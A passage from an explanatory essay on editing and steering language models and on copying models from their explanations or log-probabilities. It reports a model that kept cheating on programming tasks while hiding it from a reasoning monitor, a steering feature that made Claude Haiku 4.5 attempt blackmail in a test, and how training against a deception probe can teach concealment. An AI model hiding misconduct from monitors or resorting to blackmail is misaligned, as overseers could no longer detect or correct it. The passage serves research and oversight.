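Hase and colleagues' result undermines the natural assumption that finding where a network stores a fact tells an editor where to change it. Understanding may still have helped, since their edits treated an MLP as a lookup table and acted at the last word of the subject. An edit can also leave related facts unchanged. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still recommend visiting it on a trip to Seattle, and Roi Cohen and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) that edited models often miss such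 consequences.

### Adding a direction while the model runs

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the chosen direction, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour that v represents, and a negative α pushes it away. To get v, researchers usually collect responses that show a trait and responses that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. They can also take v from a sparse autoencoder's list of features or train it on examples.

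The formula also shows where side effects come from. Suppose v has length 1 and the activation has a component of 2 along it. With α = 3, that component becomes 5. The component along any other direction w, also of length 1, changes by 3 × (w·v). If the model uses w for arithmetic and w·v = 0.2, the arithmetic component shifts by 0.6 as a side effect. Doubling α doubles this unwanted shift too. Steering usually applies the same push to every word, even where the trait is irrelevant.

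Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated the comparison in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Given a description of a trait, such as flattery, a language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage it and questions that bring it out. Steering with the resulting vectors made two small open-weight models more malicious, more flattering or more likely to make things up. The researchers also fine-tuned models on data that produced these traits, then steered against the traits. This reduced the traits but also lowered the models' scores on general knowledge.

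Chen and colleagues also used a less obvious method that did less damage. They used a vector to steer the model *towards* the bad trait during fine-tuning, then removed the vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, fine-tuning did less to build it into the weights. A developer would be unlikely to think of this without some idea of how the network represents traits, so it is one of the better examples of understanding leading to a new kind of control.

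### Steering compared with simply asking

The obvious alternative to steering is to put an instruction in the prompt. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared the two by having Gemma models include particular concepts in their answers. Each answer got a score from 0 to 2 that combined use of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. Prompting averaged about 0.89, the best method that used a single steering vector about 0.54, and steering with sparse-autoencoder features about 0.17.

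Steering falls further behind prompting as requests get more specific. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested requests at three levels, such as enthusiasm (broad), celebratory emphasis (narrower) and the word "hooray" (narrowest). On Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored around 3 out of 4 at every level. Steering with a difference of averages fell from 2.76 for broad requests to 0.07 for the narrowest, and a trained steering vector fell from 2.94 to 1.72. For broad personality traits, steering was about as good as prompting. The drop on narrower requests makes sense, because averaging over many enthusiastic sentences preserves the enthusiasm but loses any particular word.

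Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how steering affects a model's other abilities. They used Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a plain description such as "be funny" into a set of features and strengths. Two Llama models answered 171 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects in 14 styles, and another language model rated the style and coherence of each answer out of 5.

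| Model and method | Requested style | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, steering | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, no request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, steering | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

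Steering lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points and the larger one's by about 13. The worst results came from styles that people don't normally use to answer exam questions. When Auto Steer made the smaller model more "educational", its accuracy fell to 24.7%, about what guessing would give.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance and that the trade-off is fundamental. The first conclusion is weaker than it sounds because prompting hardly changed the larger model's style, and a method that does almost nothing will have few side effects. A fairer test would compare the damage when each method changes style by the same amount. The study also tested only one steering tool, with automatic settings, which isn't enough to establish that every kind of steering involves this trade-off. Still, a loss of 20 points is a good reason not to use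 that tool on anything important.

### Two features for green

Steering also fails when researchers choose the wrong direction. They normally label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features in one model that both seemed to represent "green" by these measures. Both were active when the model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

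The researchers found the difference by looking at which later features each one influences. The first influences features for naming colours, and the second influences features for the colour codes used in web pages. Suppressing the second did change the answer when the question asked for green's code.

Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in ten similar groups by how likely each was to change an answer. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5. With the usual labels, Claude scored 0.446, only slightly better than chance. Adding the later features improved the score to 0.355. Deeper understanding therefore helped slightly in predicting the effect of an intervention, though ten groups is a small test.

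The same technique picked out one of several features related to desperation. Adding that feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail in a test scenario, while adding the others had no effect. An auditor who trusted the features' labels could easily have added one of the others instead and concluded that the model was safe.

### From a push to a permanent edit

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to find out which parts of the network to edit, instead of adding it everywhere. The parts are attention heads, which move information between words, and single neurons in the MLPs. Each part with weights W receives a rank-one edit:

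ΔW = λukᵀ

The vector u points along the steering direction, so the edit can't move the part's output in any other direction. The vector k points along Wᵀv, which makes the edit strongest on inputs where the part already had most influence on the behaviour. The size λ depends on g, the cosine between v and the part's average output:

λ is proportional to sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0)

With a threshold t of 0.1, a head with g = 0.4 gets an edit proportional to 0.3. A head with g = −0.4 gets an equally large edit that suppresses it, and a head with g = 0.05 gets none. The method needs no training, and the edited model runs at its normal speed.

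When performance on other tasks was held equal, Sun and colleagues' method, Steer2Edit, beat the best steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. This is evidence that knowing which parts of a model matter can reduce the side effects of changing it. Hase and colleagues' result might have led people to doubt this, but the two results are compatible if Steer2Edit's advantage comes from leaving unrelated parts alone. However, these figures compare Steer2Edit only with steering, which is often less effective than a well-written prompt.

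### Models with a labelled term for each concept

Developers can avoid searching for the right part by building a model whose parts are labelled from the start. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed this for image classifiers in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their network first predicts concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing or bone spurs in a knee X-ray. It then predicts the bird's species or the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct that concept, and the final prediction changes accordingly. But people have to label the concepts in the training data, and the list of concepts may leave out something the task needs.

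*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Nobody had a suitable list of concepts, so the team built a system that extracted more than 33,000 from millions of documents and labelled over a trillion tokens of text.

Steerling's concepts sit between the main network and the final step, which gives every possible next word a score. Each concept adds a term to that score, and an unlabelled part adds whatever the concepts don't capture. An invented example shows this for two words that might follow "The player's knee needs".

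| Part of the score | "surgery" | "rest" |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Sport | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| All other concepts | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Unlabelled part | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.8 |

If these were the only two words, the model would choose "surgery" with a probability of 0.55. Removing the medicine concept lowers the scores to 0.5 and 0.9, and the probability of "surgery" to 0.40. The sum is exact, as in the loan formula, so no separate method has to estimate how much medicine contributed.

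That exactness covers only the last step. An ordinary network still computes how strongly each concept applies, and nobody can read its calculations in the same way. Once the edited model writes "rest" instead of "surgery", it computes new concept strengths for everything that follows. The unlabelled part could also carry the information an auditor is looking for. Madsen and colleagues report that larger models in their experiments put more of each prediction through the concepts. This is encouraging, but an auditor would still want to know what remained outside them.

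Steerling scored within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the concepts made models slightly worse, but the effect did not grow with scale. The concepts take up 4% of Steerling's weights, and Madsen and colleagues expect them to take up less than 1% in the largest models. These results support Rudin's view that readable models need not be much less accurate, and extend it to language, where she had no examples. But Steerling is far smaller than the leading models, and nobody has tested whether the pattern holds at their size.

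### Changing behaviour from outside

A great advantage of prompting and fine-tuning is that they work on models nobody understands. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, by Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), describes a more systematic way to use prompts. The researchers add, remove or replace one idea in a prompt at a time, for example replacing a sheep with a goat. They record which changes have the effect they want, and a language model summarises the results as a list of good and bad strategies. Edits that followed the list succeeded 1.86 times as often as edits made without it.

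The comparison doesn't include steering, and two of the three main tasks involved making models do worse, so the figure is weak evidence about repairs. Still, the method produced knowledge about particular models that users can act on without seeing activations. For example, adding irrelevant variables to a mathematics problem confused GPT-5 but had little effect on Gemini 2.5 models.

Fine-tuning can also produce a direction for changing a model's behaviour later. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes two small fine-tunes, one towards a behaviour and one towards its opposite. Subtracting one set of weight changes from the other gives a direction in the weights. Shifting the weights along that direction often carries over to new situations better than activation steering does.

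Methods that don't require understanding a model's internals have weaknesses too. A user's prompts may override a model's instructions, whereas an edit to the weights stays in place. Fine-tuning can cause unintended changes in behaviour, so some researchers use knowledge of the internals to limit which parts it updates. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) reports improvements of up to 11.4% in mathematical reasoning from updating as little as 1.59% of a model's components, with little effect on general knowledge.

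### A large gain from 0.016% of the weights

An even smaller edit attracted wide attention in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and asked it to make the model better at mathematics without gradient descent. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The MIT team predicted that language models that reason about weights would soon replace today's training methods.

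The small model had been failing mostly because it repeated itself until it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens. Before the edit, 93% of its answers hit this limit, compared with 33% afterwards (Franzen, 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*). Astra had help with the diagnosis, because its instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem, as *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

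Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the next steps from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a repetitive version. It averaged the activations for each kind and subtracted, which gave a "loop direction" u. It then edited columns of the weight matrices that write to the residual stream in two layers. Each column w became:

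w − α(u·w)u

With α = 1, the column no longer adds anything along u. With α = 6, Astra's final choice, a column that used to add 1 unit along u now adds −5, which pushes the model out of loops.

Finding the loop direction took 15 minutes, and choosing the columns and the strength took about 8 hours of trial and error. On practice problems, removing it from every column in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while removing a random direction gave only 12.5%. The final edit, which used 64 columns in each layer, reached 55%. Understanding guided the edit in that the direction came from a correct diagnosis, and a random one hardly helped. But Astra didn't need to know why the model loops or how it does mathematics.

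Astra also didn't need to read the weights as a programmer reads code. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) notes that only experiments on tiny networks used raw weights without other tools. For Qwen, Astra wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems. Wang and colleagues show that the edit is a special case of activation steering in which the strength depends on the current activations. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) thinks a good human researcher could have done the same.

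The most informative comparison comes from *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026), which used ordinary gradient descent. Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients, using the model's own correct answers, and needed no theory of what was wrong. The training took 2 to 9 minutes on one chip. The table gives MATH-500 scores at the long limit. They are comparable only within one tester's rows, because Syed counted only finished answers.

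| Tester | Edit | Weights changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry | Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% |
| Barry | Astra's direction, with columns and strengths from a standard optimisation program | 16,291 | 51.7% |
| Barry | Same program, with a direction from a simple repetition detector | 16,271 | 47.8% |
| Syed | Astra's edit | 131,072 | 52.1% |
| Syed | Gradient descent | 1,398 | 45.7% |
| Syed | Astra's edit and a larger gradient edit at half strength | 270,764 | 62.2% |

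Astra's edit worked better than gradient descent when the model could reason at length, but worse at every limit up to 16,000 tokens. Combining the two worked better than either alone. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed also trained weights at random positions. This failed with 1,398 weights, but with 139,750, about as many as Astra had edited, it worked as well as training carefully chosen ones. An edit of that size therefore doesn't need carefully chosen positions to stop the loops, as long as training sets the values.

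Syed worked out what the gradient edit did only after making it, and the edit helped Syed understand the network. The most concentrated part of the edit amounted to adding the same few vectors at every word, and adding those vectors directly to the unedited model gave about the same accuracy.

The unedited model already scored 41.0% on MATH-500 with its written reasoning switched off, so the edit mostly removed an obstacle, as Takehi and colleagues acknowledge. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that when Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, the score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. It also reports that the team ran Astra only once with each budget, and that an attempt with 25 test runs instead of 50 reached just 14.1%.

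### Training a model on its own readings

Developers can also use what they learn about a model's internals during training. The mildest use is to correct the training data. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data and code, describes how Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes without losing the broader benefits of the training.

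Goodfire has also trained a model directly on such readings. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Goodfire's researchers used probes to estimate from a model's activations whether it was making something up, then turned those estimates into rewards for further training of Gemma 3 12B. The resulting model was 58% less likely to state such falsehoods, and its scores on standard tests did not drop noticeably.

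Many safety researchers worry about this second use. Suppose a developer trains a model with:

reward = task score − λ × deception reading

If a model is rewarded for lowering a probe's deception reading, it can deceive less or represent deception in a way the probe doesn't recognise. The reading falls either way, so the developer can't tell which has happened. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called training a model on the signals people use to inspect it "the most forbidden technique" in a 2025 essay of that name.

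Reasoning traces provide good evidence of this problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its trace revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in the trace. Activations may be harder to disguise than words, because the model computes with them, but Henry's example of a probe that missed every case shows that they can be disguised.

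Neel Nanda defended this line of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). His position seems right for research, since the danger depends heavily on the method. Removing bad examples from the data creates little pressure for the model to change in ways that make a probe's readings misleading. Penalising the probe's output by gradient descent creates the most, because it directly adjusts the activations that the probe reads. A developer who penalises a probe's output should at least keep other probes out of training and check whether they agree with the first.

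OpenAI's interest in Goodfire has made the dispute more pressing. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Sam Altman spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its models had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that he was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher.

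Cammarata argues that neural networks are less tangled than they look. His example is a neuron in an old image classifier that responds to both cars and cats, apparently because both contain a V shape. If he is right, an editor could predict that weakening this neuron would affect the classifier's recognition of cats as well as cars. Critics quoted in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) are unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models.

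So far, Goodfire's announced role at OpenAI is to evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring, as one of four outside organisations named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. If OpenAI also began to train its models on Goodfire's readings, Goodfire would need different readings to assess them.

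## How much an explanation helps someone copy a model

Assessors like Goodfire work under an agreement with the developer, but most explanations go to customers, and a rival can become a customer. How much an explanation helps someone copy a model depends on what the service already returns for each query. If it returns exact probabilities, a simple model is easy to copy anyway, and an explanation saves only a few queries. If it returns only decisions, some explanations reveal much more.

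### Four applicants are enough

Suppose the lender offers its model to brokers online. A broker enters an applicant's details and gets back the probability of approval. A rival opens an account. It knows that the model is a logistic regression and which three features the model uses, but not the weights. The rival enters the refused applicant's details, then three variations with one change each.

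| Income | Debt | Years employed | Probability returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 2 | 0.3543 | −0.6 |
| 50 | 20 | 2 | 0.4750 | −0.1 |
| 40 | 10 | 2 | 0.5987 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 20 | 5 | 0.5000 | 0.0 |

The rival calculates the last column itself, as ln(p / (1 − p)), which makes each row a linear equation. An extra 10 of income adds 0.5 to the score, so the weight on income is 0.05. Taking 10 off the debt adds 1.0, so the weight on debt is −0.10. Three more years in work add 0.6, so the weight on years in work is 0.20. Subtracting the contributions of income, debt and years in work from the first score gives the starting value, −0.6 − 2.0 + 2.0 − 0.4 = −1, and completes the rival's copy of the model.

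Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed how widely this method works in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. A logistic regression with d features has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 queries are enough if they vary every feature independently, no matter how much data the owner used. Copying models trained on public datasets took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. More complicated models need more queries. A small neural network with 2,225 weights took 11,125 queries to produce a copy that agreed with it more than 99.9% of the time.

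Rounding the probabilities would give the lender only limited protection. With whole percentages, the same four queries give weights of 0.054, −0.102 and 0.206, and further queries would reduce the errors. Returning only "approved" or "refused" is a better defence, because the rival then has to search for the point where the decision changes, for example by trying one debt after another until it finds 14. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries without probabilities, though their copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs for several kinds of model. A copy of the loan model made this way would reproduce the decisions but not the probabilities, because doubling all four numbers in the formula changes the probabilities without changing any decision.

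### One gradient, or one SHAP explanation

For the loan model, the gradient of the probability (its response to a small change in each feature) is:

gradient = p(1 − p) × weights

For the refused applicant, p(1 − p) is 0.3543 × 0.6457 = 0.2288, and the gradient is 0.0114 for income, −0.0229 for debt and 0.0458 for years employed. Dividing the gradient by 0.2288 gives all three weights, and the applicant's score then gives the starting value, so copying the model takes one query instead of four.

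SHAP values for the score reveal just as much in this case. The refused applicant's values were −0.5 for income, −0.5 for debt and −0.4 for years, and the applicant differed from the average by −10, 5 and −2 on those features. Dividing each value by the matching difference gives 0.05, −0.10 and 0.20. A rival who doesn't know the averages can instead compare the explanations of two applicants who differ in every feature.

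*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended the result for gradients to networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit in such a network adds up weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. As long as the same units are active, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays the same. The attacker searches along a straight line through the space of inputs for a point where the gradient changes. At that point a unit has switched on or off, and the change in the gradient gives that unit's weights, apart from their sign. The attacker then uses ordinary queries to determine the signs.

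When an attacker can see gradients, the number of queries needed to copy a network with h hidden units grows in proportion to h log h, however many inputs the network has. Without gradients, the attacker needs more queries by a factor of roughly the number of inputs. The proof requires that no unit's weights be a linear combination of the others', so it doesn't cover networks with more hidden units than inputs. It also doesn't cover networks with more than one hidden layer.

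Milli and colleagues also tried a simpler method on image classifiers, training a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without them. For two larger networks that classify photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients, as some saliency maps do, made practically no difference. A company that returns numerical gradients to customers therefore makes its model much easier to copy, but gradients helped less with the more complex networks, and nobody has shown that they help with the largest ones.

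### Counterfactuals mark the boundary

A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest case that would have received the other decision, such as the refused applicant's case with a debt of 14. That case lies on the boundary where the model's decisions change. Without the explanation, someone trying to copy a model that returns only decisions would need many queries to find that point.

Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several counterfactuals, which is good for applicants but also for rivals. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that a debt of 14, an income of 52 or 5 years in work would each have brought approval. Anyone who knows that the model adds up its features can turn these three facts into the whole decision rule. The lender approves an applicant when:

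(income − 40)/12 + (20 − debt)/6 + (years employed − 2)/3 ≥ 1

For the average applicant, with an income of 50, a debt of 15 and 4 years in work, the left side is 2.33, so the lender approves. The rule comes from a single letter, and it gives the right decision for every other applicant too.

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one counterfactual can be enough to copy a linear model, depending on how the lender defines "nearest". If the lender uses straight-line distance, the nearest approved applicant has 0.57 more income, 1.14 less debt and 2.29 more years in work. These changes have the same ratio as the weights, 1 to −2 to 4, because the shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle. If the lender instead adds up the sizes of the changes, a counterfactual may alter only one feature, and Otto and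 colleagues' method needs one more counterfactual than there are features. An explanation that mentions only debt is therefore easier for the applicant to act on and reveals less about the model.

The lender could also add a safety margin and recommend a debt of 13. This gives little protection, because Otto and colleagues' method then needs only one additional ordinary query for each counterfactual. However, their results assume that the attacker can get exact counterfactuals for cases they choose and that features can take any value.

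Decision trees require a different method because they split the data on one feature at a time. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) showed how to reconstruct these trees exactly. Suppose a lender's tree approves anyone with a debt of at most 15 and at least 2 years in work, and the attacker considers debts from 0 to 40 and from 0 to 20 years in work.

1. The attacker asks about the middle of the range, a debt of 20 and 10 years in work. The lender refuses, and the nearest approved case has a debt of 15. The attacker divides the range there.
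2. In the part with debts above 15, the service finds no approved case, so the attacker marks the whole part as refused.
3. In the other part, the middle case gets approval, and the nearest refusal within that part has just under 2 years in work. The attacker divides it there.
4. Neither of the two remaining pieces contains a case with the opposite decision, so the map is complete after five queries.

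This method also works on random forests, which combine many trees. The copy makes the same decisions as the original on every possible input. Earlier attacks that used counterfactuals trained an approximate copy and couldn't guarantee this. In the worst case, the number of queries grows very quickly with the number of features, but in the experiments it grew more slowly than the size of the forest.

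The method works only if the service always finds the nearest counterfactual and searches only inside a region the attacker chooses, which deployed services rarely allow. A lender writing to refused applicants, for example, has no reason to tell them the nearest profile it would approve with debts between 0 and 15. The result proves that counterfactuals contain enough information to copy a forest, but not that an ordinary customer could copy one.

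### Separating the explanation from the attack

Most services that explain their predictions use something closer to LIME or SHAP. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) describes an attack that uses both kinds of explanation to choose its queries. The attack starts with a few known cases. It sends one to the service, takes the three features that the explanation ranks highest, and makes new cases by changing those features. It repeats this until it reaches its query limit, then trains a copy on all the cases and the service's decisions about them.

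LIME also helps to choose the new values. For tables of numbers, it normally sorts each feature into four bins and reports the bin the case falls into, for example "debt between 11 and 24". The attack tries values just beyond the edges of that bin. SHAP doesn't report bins, so the attack moves each value by a fixed step instead.

AUTOLYCUS used 1,000 queries to copy a logistic regression trained on a standard dataset of adults' incomes, and the copy agreed with the original 99.8% of the time. Oksuz and colleagues compare this favourably with the 1,485 queries that Tramèr and colleagues used against Amazon's service, but Tramèr's plain method needs only 109 queries for a 108-feature version of the same data when it has direct access to exact probabilities. AUTOLYCUS is more useful when a service hides its probabilities, or against decision trees. It copied a tree for the same data with 93.7%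 agreement in 1,000 queries, while an exact method took 18,323.

One defence that Oksuz and colleagues tested was adding random noise to LIME's bin edges. The attack worked slightly better as a result, because the noise made the cases it tried more varied. This suggests that the attack didn't depend on exact information about the model.

*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by separating the parts of AUTOLYCUS, using 30 combinations of six datasets and five kinds of model. Replacing SHAP's ranking of the features with a random choice hardly changed the copy's agreement with the original model. Compared with the random choice, SHAP's ranking changed agreement by an average of −0.16 percentage points (95% interval −1.77 to 1.35). LIME's ranking gave no systematic advantage either.

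The bin edges helped by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41. But LIME's default edges are the quartiles of the data the service gave it. An edge at a debt of 24, for example, means that a quarter of the people in that data owe more than 24. It doesn't show where the lender starts to refuse people. An outsider with some similar data can compute much the same edges. In the 12 combinations where the service's edges had clearly helped, the outsider's worked as well.

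The table shows how often the copy agreed with the original. The two middle columns are for a dataset that matches soil and weather measurements to 17 crops. The edges mattered most on this dataset.

| Information used to choose queries | Crops, logistic regression | Crops, decision tree | Average of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations or edges | 38.9% | 40.0% | 68.8% |
| The service's feature rankings | 39.5% | 39.7% | 69.6% |
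| The service's rankings and bin edges | 80.4% | 77.6% | 76.3% |
| The outsider's own edges | 82.3% | 77.9% | 76.8% |
| Cutpurse | 91.6% | 89.9% | 80.1% |

Cutpurse, the attack in the last row, uses no explanations. It uses the outsider's own bin edges, generates more varied cases and searches between pairs of cases that got different decisions. On datasets with continuous features, it beat AUTOLYCUS by 7.0 points, and by 16.3 points when AUTOLYCUS lacked the bin edges. Withholding the edges would therefore stop one published attack, but not a well-prepared attacker.

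The outsider doesn't need much data to do this. With a single example of each crop, the outsider's edges worked about as well as the service's for both models in the table. The service's edges were clearly better, by 5.4 points on average, only when the outsider had no examples of most classes. Cutpurse also did worse than AUTOLYCUS on datasets made up entirely of categories, where quartiles mean little.

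Magara and colleagues tested tabular data and mostly used the default settings of LIME and SHAP. Their attacker also knows what kind of model to train, receives probabilities and has some suitable data. The results may not hold for neural networks or other kinds of explanation, and the researchers don't claim that explanations are harmless in general.

AUTOLYCUS also uses only the order of the features and ignores the sizes of the SHAP values, so the experiment doesn't contradict the loan example, where two exact SHAP explanations gave all three weights. A lender worried about imitation could tell applicants that debt and income counted most against them, without giving the exact figures. That would satisfy many applicants and give a rival very little help in copying the model.

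### Other people's data

An explanation can also reveal something about the people whose records trained the model, most directly when it uses a real person as the counterfactual. A lender might tell an applicant, "Someone with an income of 41, a debt of 13 and 2 years in work was approved." If that person is an actual customer, the lender has disclosed their finances, and a neighbour or colleague might recognise them. Otto and colleagues cite researchers who have tried to reduce this risk by anonymising the example, which also makes the explanation less accurate. The lender can avoid the problem by computing an invented case instead.

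Explanations can also help someone work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. This is harmful when membership is secret, for example if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease. Magara and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Shokri, Strobel and Zick, which found that feature-based explanations can increase this risk, and a 2026 study by Ezzeddine and colleagues, which found the same for counterfactual explanations.

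Copying a model can reveal its training data, even when the model provides no explanations. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a type of logistic regression that stores some of its training examples in its formula. By solving for the formula's unknown numbers, they recovered recognisable images of handwritten digits from the training data. They also copied a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries and used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in its training data. Without the copy, the reconstruction would have taken about 800,000 queries. A lender may therefore need to guard against copying to protect its customers' data, even if it considers the model itself too simple to be worth protecting.

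### One layer of a commercial language model

Customers of some commercial language models can request log-probabilities as well as text. These are the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used log-probabilities to recover the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

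The last layer turns a few thousand activations into a score for every token in a vocabulary of up to about 100,000, which leaves a pattern in the scores. Suppose a tiny model has two final activations, a and b, and three words whose scores are a, b and a + b. Anyone who sees a few lists of scores can notice that the third score is always the sum of the other two, so the model must be computing all three from only two numbers. With a real model, an attacker collects thousands of lists and calculates how many of the scores can vary independently. That number is the model's width, which is the number of activations that go into the last layer. The same calculation gives the layer's weights, except that the attacker can't tell exactly how the model arranges those activations.

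OpenAI returned only the five most likely tokens with each answer. But customers could set a "logit bias", which raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to stop a model from using a certain word. Carlini and colleagues used it to raise four tokens at a time into the top five, read their log-probabilities and subtracted the bias. After enough queries, they had a score for every token.

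In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini et al. (2024) found a width of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and OpenAI confirmed both. They also worked out the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 but kept them secret at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering the last layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness and published an estimate of about 4,096 for the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

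This was the first time anyone had extracted exact weights from a deployed language model of this kind, but they recovered only the last layer, which is far from a working copy. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for that layer and no obvious way to extract the layers below it, because the steps between layers aren't linear.

OpenAI and Google changed their services after Carlini and colleagues warned them about the attack. The paper doesn't specify the changes, but it recommends options such as forbidding customers to combine logit bias with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that the major models no longer accept the queries the attack relies on, and *From Models to Services* (2026) also describes restrictions on logit bias and log-probabilities.

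Many services still return log-probabilities. According to *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI and DeepSeek both document an option to return up to 20 per token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the models it could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned between 5 and 20. Restricting logit bias first makes sense, since every version of Carlini and colleagues' attack required it.

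Removing log-probabilities altogether would also deprive honest customers of a way to check whether a provider has quietly replaced or altered the model they pay for. Finlayson and colleagues point out that customers can do this because the pattern in a model's scores works like a signature. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* looks for such changes with even less information, the log-probabilities of a single token in reply to a short, fixed prompt. These checks help hold providers to account, and a rival gains little from them. A rival that wants a language model's abilities has less use for its exact weights because it can train its own model on the original's answers or, where it can get them, its reasoning traces.

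## Does hiding a model's reasoning stop others from imitating it?

When a rival trains a model on another model's outputs, researchers call the original model the teacher and the rival's model the student. The student learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, so it learns most from text that spells out every step. For example, if the text gives only the answer to 1,234 × 5,678, which is 7,006,652, the student has to learn to produce it in a single step. A reasoning trace might instead show 1,234 multiplied by 5,000, 600, 70 and 8, and then the results added together. Each step is easy, and the same method works for other numbers. The trace doesn't have to faithfully describe what the teacher computed, as long as the steps lead to the right answer.

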